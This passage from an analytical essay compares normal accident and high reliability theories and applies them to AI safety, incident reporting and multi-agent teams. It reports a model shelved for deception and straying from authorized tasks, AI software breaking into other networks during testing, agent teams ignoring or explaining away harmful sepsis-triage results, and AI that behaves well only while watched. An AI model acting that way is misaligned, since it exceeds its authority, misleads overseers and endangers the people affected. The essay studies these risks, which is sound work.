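Leveson and colleagues, who quote the footnote, argue that the chart fails anyway. Nuclear weapons and airliners have very good safety records despite being in its dangerous corner, while mining, which is lower down, has always been dangerous. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as accident-prone manufacturing, but this example is weak because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Perrow's broader defence is that the theory was never meant to predict the total number of accidents. Most accidents, including those in mines, come from the failure of a single component, which the theory does not cover.

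This defence leaves the theory with very little to explain, which was the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's first objection in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). Two years later he argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, and doubted that any accident was. Perrow can answer that a rare kind of accident still matters if it could kill thousands of people. Hopkins also thought that the theory's concepts were ill-defined and that some of its crucial claims seemed wrong.

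Hopkins also objected that adding group interests and power to Perrow's theory, as Sagan did, replaces the theory rather than expands it. Perrow welcomed the additions, but much of Sagan's evidence may not depend on complexity or tight coupling. An air force that prefers new weapons to safety devices, or a unit that hides its mistakes, would be dangerous in a simple system too. Separating the two explanations would require comparing organizations with similar interests but different technology. Sagan studied only one command system, so his evidence against the optimists is stronger than his evidence for Perrow's explanation.

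In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. However long a system goes without a normal accident, it could still have one tomorrow. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The bomber's crash at Thule was an outside shock if the system was the warning network, but an interaction between parts if the system included the bomber. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because, even if it is a truism, society does not act on it.

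Researchers could test the weaker claim that some designs are more dangerous than others. Leveson and colleagues suggest classifying systems by their actual designs instead of by industry, and measuring complexity and coupling directly. Researchers could then check whether the systems that score higher have more accidents of Perrow's kind for the same amount of activity and a similar hazard. This still wouldn't test the claim that an accident will happen "eventually".

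Leveson and colleagues also argue that both theories confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost although its parts worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The same problem is severe in nuclear forces, because a bomber force that takes off promptly whenever the alarm sounds is very reliable, and that reliability makes a false alarm dangerous.

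Backups are only one way to make a system safer, and Leveson and colleagues rank them among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen its coupling, as happened in air traffic control. They don't have to foresee every failure to prepare for one. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if no one knows what might sink it.

The disagreement with Perrow on this point is smaller than it looks. He too recommends redesign, and he thinks almost all systems that began complex and tightly coupled have become less so. Leveson and colleagues accept that simpler, looser designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Perrow writes that Canadian reactors are reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient. For nuclear weapons, looser coupling reduces readiness, and engineers cannot decide alone how much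 readiness to give up.

### Decisions made before anyone uses the system

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks the debate between the two theories has drawn attention away from how armed forces buy their software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, a contractor finishes the requirements, the design and the code in turn, and users test the system near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change much. Ding's alternative, "software development lifecycle theory", predicts confusing displays, undiscovered weaknesses and known faults that nobody fixes.

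Ding begins with a Patriot missile battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. He argues that this was not a normal accident, because people already understood the cause, and that a better safety culture in the Army would not have prevented it.

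The first of his four main cases is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The display gave altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to work out the rate by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for a rate indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. The 153-page official investigation contains more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA.

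In the 2003 Iraq war, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. It shot down two of them, killing three airmen, and the pilot of the third destroyed the battery after its radar locked on to his plane. Exercises had shown that the system was bad at telling friend from foe. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station controlled the propellers. The designers of the ship's touch-screen controls had not consulted the Navy's experts on how people use machines. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

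The fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, is a success. The US Air Force planned flights with software that Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, had developed through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, users told the team what they needed, and the team made several repairs within 12 hours. The airlift carried more than 120,000 people.

Ding leaves some room for the older theories. Two Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks, the kind of unexpected interaction Perrow describes, and the *McCain*'s crew were exhausted and poorly trained. Ding is less fair to Perrow when he says that normal accident theory neglects what happens before a system enters service, since Perrow blames the design more than the operators. That criticism fits high reliability theory better. Ding's point about the period before service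 also applies to NORAD, which had to run its warning system on unsuitable standard computers.

Ding's sample has the weakness that Perrow saw in accident investigations, because he does not compare the three systems that had disasters with other systems built using the waterfall method. The method was common in the US military, so plenty of those systems must have had no disaster. All his cases are American, and the only success is a 17-day operation. The stakes there were also lower, because a planning error might have sent an aircraft up without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Ding doubts that continuous updating without fixed requirements would suit nuclear command and control.

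## What the book's lessons mean for AI

### How the debate reached AI

The debate over normal accidents reached AI through weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own. He judged such a weapon by the damage it could do before a person could correct it. Weapons of the same type could share a fault, so a whole fleet might start attacking its own side at once. Scharre cites Sagan's book only in a footnote, as a source on near-accidents with nuclear weapons. The footnote follows the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a computer warning of five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov was supposed to report an attack, but he thought a real first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre wants people to keep this kind of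 control over weapons. But human control did not prevent the first of the Patriot shootdowns he describes in Iraq, which a person approved after the computer misidentified a British jet as a missile.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, used Sagan more directly, citing the book on nuclear false alarms, the tight coupling of the warning network, and the way operators trade safety against performance. Maas argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power, because the systems are opaque and often act too fast for a person to step in. But he allowed exceptions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, yet courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to spot errors. By his own account, the theory fits some uses of AI much better than others, so he goes too far when he tells regulators to treat normal accidents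 as inevitable.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) takes the optimists' side. It cites Perrow and a 1999 summary of high reliability research by Weick and two colleagues, but not Sagan, and its one-sentence version of Perrow's theory leaves out tight coupling. Dietterich thinks people and AI should together form a high reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms. Police could check every alarm by hand at an event, but not in a gunfight.

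Dietterich also wants AI to monitor its human team for problems such as overconfidence and have the power to halt operations. Sagan's findings are a reason for caution, since the monitor would be one more part that could fail. Halting is also safe only in settings where stopping does no harm, such as a carrier's flight deck.

### Safety and competing goals

Sagan thought safety was only one of several goals that organizations pursue. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on other disasters. They argue that people often knew about the hazards beforehand but failed to act because of social, political and economic pressures. Perrow would agree about several of their examples, such as Challenger and Bhopal, which he never counted as normal accidents. Kroll and colleagues also describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety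 work on a new subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed.

OpenAI supplied evidence for both theories in the autumn of 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Under high reliability theory, safety requires leaders who will accept this sort of setback.

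David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Both accounts could be true, because subordinates do not always act on their leaders' priorities, as happened in NATO in 1962. The shelved release is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will act on a clear test failure. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle ambiguous results, or of how much pressure staff feel before a result reaches them. Robinson was in a good position to see that pressure, but his account is one person's judgement. It is also hard to estimate how much OpenAI lost by shelving the release, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.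 To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how often managers overrule the safety staff.

### Whether more safeguards help

Sagan returned to the dangers of backups in a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure. Any new guard might be working with terrorists, and a single traitor could defeat the whole force, a common-mode failure. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of five has a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to deal with any trouble. And an organization that feels well protected may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004),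 by the designer Don Norman, recommended the paper to readers of an online digest on computer risks.

Bunn (2004), in a reply titled *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that the size of these effects matters a great deal. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the force fails only when every guard fails, two guards are 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

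No public data were available to choose between these curves. Bunn also thought a larger force might cope better with a traitor, because it would have enough people to require two for any critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not have that effect.

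In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something close to shirking among AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work on their own. The researchers gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders who each built one part of a program. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

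The teams made worse choices than the single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models on this task, and the gap was largest for the most capable one, Mythos Preview. Its teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than its single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five points or less for the other two. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe. When they did see a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

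Adding reviewers did not reliably fix this. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program.

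Srinivasan and colleagues trace the idea of diffused responsibility to studies of bystanders and to Diane Vaughan's research on the Challenger disaster. Their review of earlier work does not mention Sagan, and their experiment tests his argument only indirectly. The coders divided up the work instead of duplicating it as Sagan's guards did. The reviewers were closer to real backups, but the main finding about them is that they didn't help enough, which is weaker than Sagan's claim that backups can do harm. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a reviewer may have overlooked the same problems as the coder it was checking. Reviewers built on different models might do better. The successful remedy is encouraging for the optimists, because it kept the team the same size and changed only who was responsible for what.

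### Learning from near-accidents

The Patriot shootdowns show how an organization can respond to an accident and still have another. After the first one, on 24 March 2003, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days later, a battery falsely detected a missile, and the operator switched the battery to "ready". Scharre reports that the operator did not know, or had forgotten, that it was in automatic mode. It fired at once and shot down a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. The Army has since corrected the faults and trains its crews on similar situations, but its first response was too narrow, much like NORAD's repairs after its false alarms.

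AI developers have been fairly open about some of their near-accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Maas had predicted that companies would be reluctant to share such details because they might reveal how a system works. He also warned that people may not recognize a near-accident with an opaque system. A model that quietly misleads its testers, for example, may leave no obvious sign, while a break-in is easy to recognize once someone finds it.

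The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes two US state laws that require AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A short deadline gets a warning out quickly, but it may not produce a reliable explanation. NORAD still lacked one four months after its false alarm of November 1979.

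California's law, as the legislature passed it in 2025, mostly defines a critical incident by harm that has already happened, such as a death after developers lose control of a model. The category closest to a near-accident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer itself must judge whether the risk is materially greater, and Sagan found that organizations tend to choose the interpretation that suits them.

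Maas proposed that regulators encourage companies to share incident reports, and Kroll and colleagues want organizations to examine themselves critically after near misses. NASA's scheme for pilots suggests that such reporting works better when people can admit a mistake without being punished. A fine for failing to report encourages a company to disclose the problems it knows about, but does little to encourage engineers to look for new ones.

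The armed forces are harder to learn from because so much of what they do is secret. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed this on CNN in September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the story relied on four unnamed sources and that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship and got the false answer that its cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to put the finding into the military's standard format, which made it look like ordinary intelligence. NORAD had likewise trusted the false report from Laredo in 1962 because of its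 supposed source. Aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the evidence and called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle's claim that it could have led to human extinction goes too far on the known facts, since a boarding would still have been several steps away from a nuclear exchange. Sagan's work raises the question of whether the officials were required to re-examine the evidence or someone happened to think of it. CNN found that the military has no single standard for verifying information produced by AI, so officials may not re-examine the next false report.

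### How far the analogy holds

Many uses of AI are easier to interrupt than a nuclear alert. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot without exposing itself to attack, and designers can build in pauses. Scharre describes how regulators did this for stock markets after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes and automated trading worsened the fall, if it didn't cause it. "Circuit breakers" now halt trading when prices drop too quickly, and they were triggered more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Such pauses provide the looser coupling that Perrow recommended. But in a war, Scharre points out, no referee can call a pause, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot recall the copies.

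Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that people have less incentive to use a technology when it is dangerous. OpenAI's shelved model fits this argument, because customers have little use for an agent that strays from its task. Airborne nuclear alert is a strong counterexample, because the Air Force feared a surprise attack enough to keep armed B-52s flying until the fifth crash, at Thule. Garfinkel's argument is strongest when a technology's faults harm its users early and often. It is weaker when the likely harm is rare or falls on other people, or when a rival seems more dangerous than the technology.

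Rivalry also limits how much one careful organization can achieve. Sagan studied a single national command, whereas several companies in different countries are developing advanced AI. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a tenth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 5.9%, and perfect safety at the first nine would only reduce it to 5%. However, if developers build their systems differently, one hidden fault is less likely to affect all of them, which is why Maas recommends such variety.

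The speed of change in AI is a particular problem for the optimists. The organizations La Porte and Consolini studied had nearly full technical knowledge of their equipment and could practise on it for years. AI developers replace their models every few months and understand them much less well. The sepsis experiment suggests that experience with one model may not carry over to the next, because the gap between a team and a single agent varied so much from model to model. But rapid replacement lets developers correct a bad design much faster than the Air Force could replace a bomber.

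The biggest difference is that an AI system, unlike the bombs at Thule, might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and look for risk in the way people, organizations and software interact. Biddle likewise compares the network break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course, and objects to reading them as a sign of bad intentions. Neither objection resolves the problem, because a system can work against its operators' checks without anything like malice. If that happens, Sagan's 2004 paper on guards is a closer guide than his 1993 book, since the threat would resemble a traitor inside the guard force. Bunn notes that protecting a facility against intelligent attackers is harder than protecting it against random faults, because attackers may find a method the designers never considered. Security planners therefore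 use "red teams", who play the attacker and search for weaknesses. A long record without accidents would also be less reassuring with such a system, because the system might behave well only while it was watched or had no opportunity to do harm.
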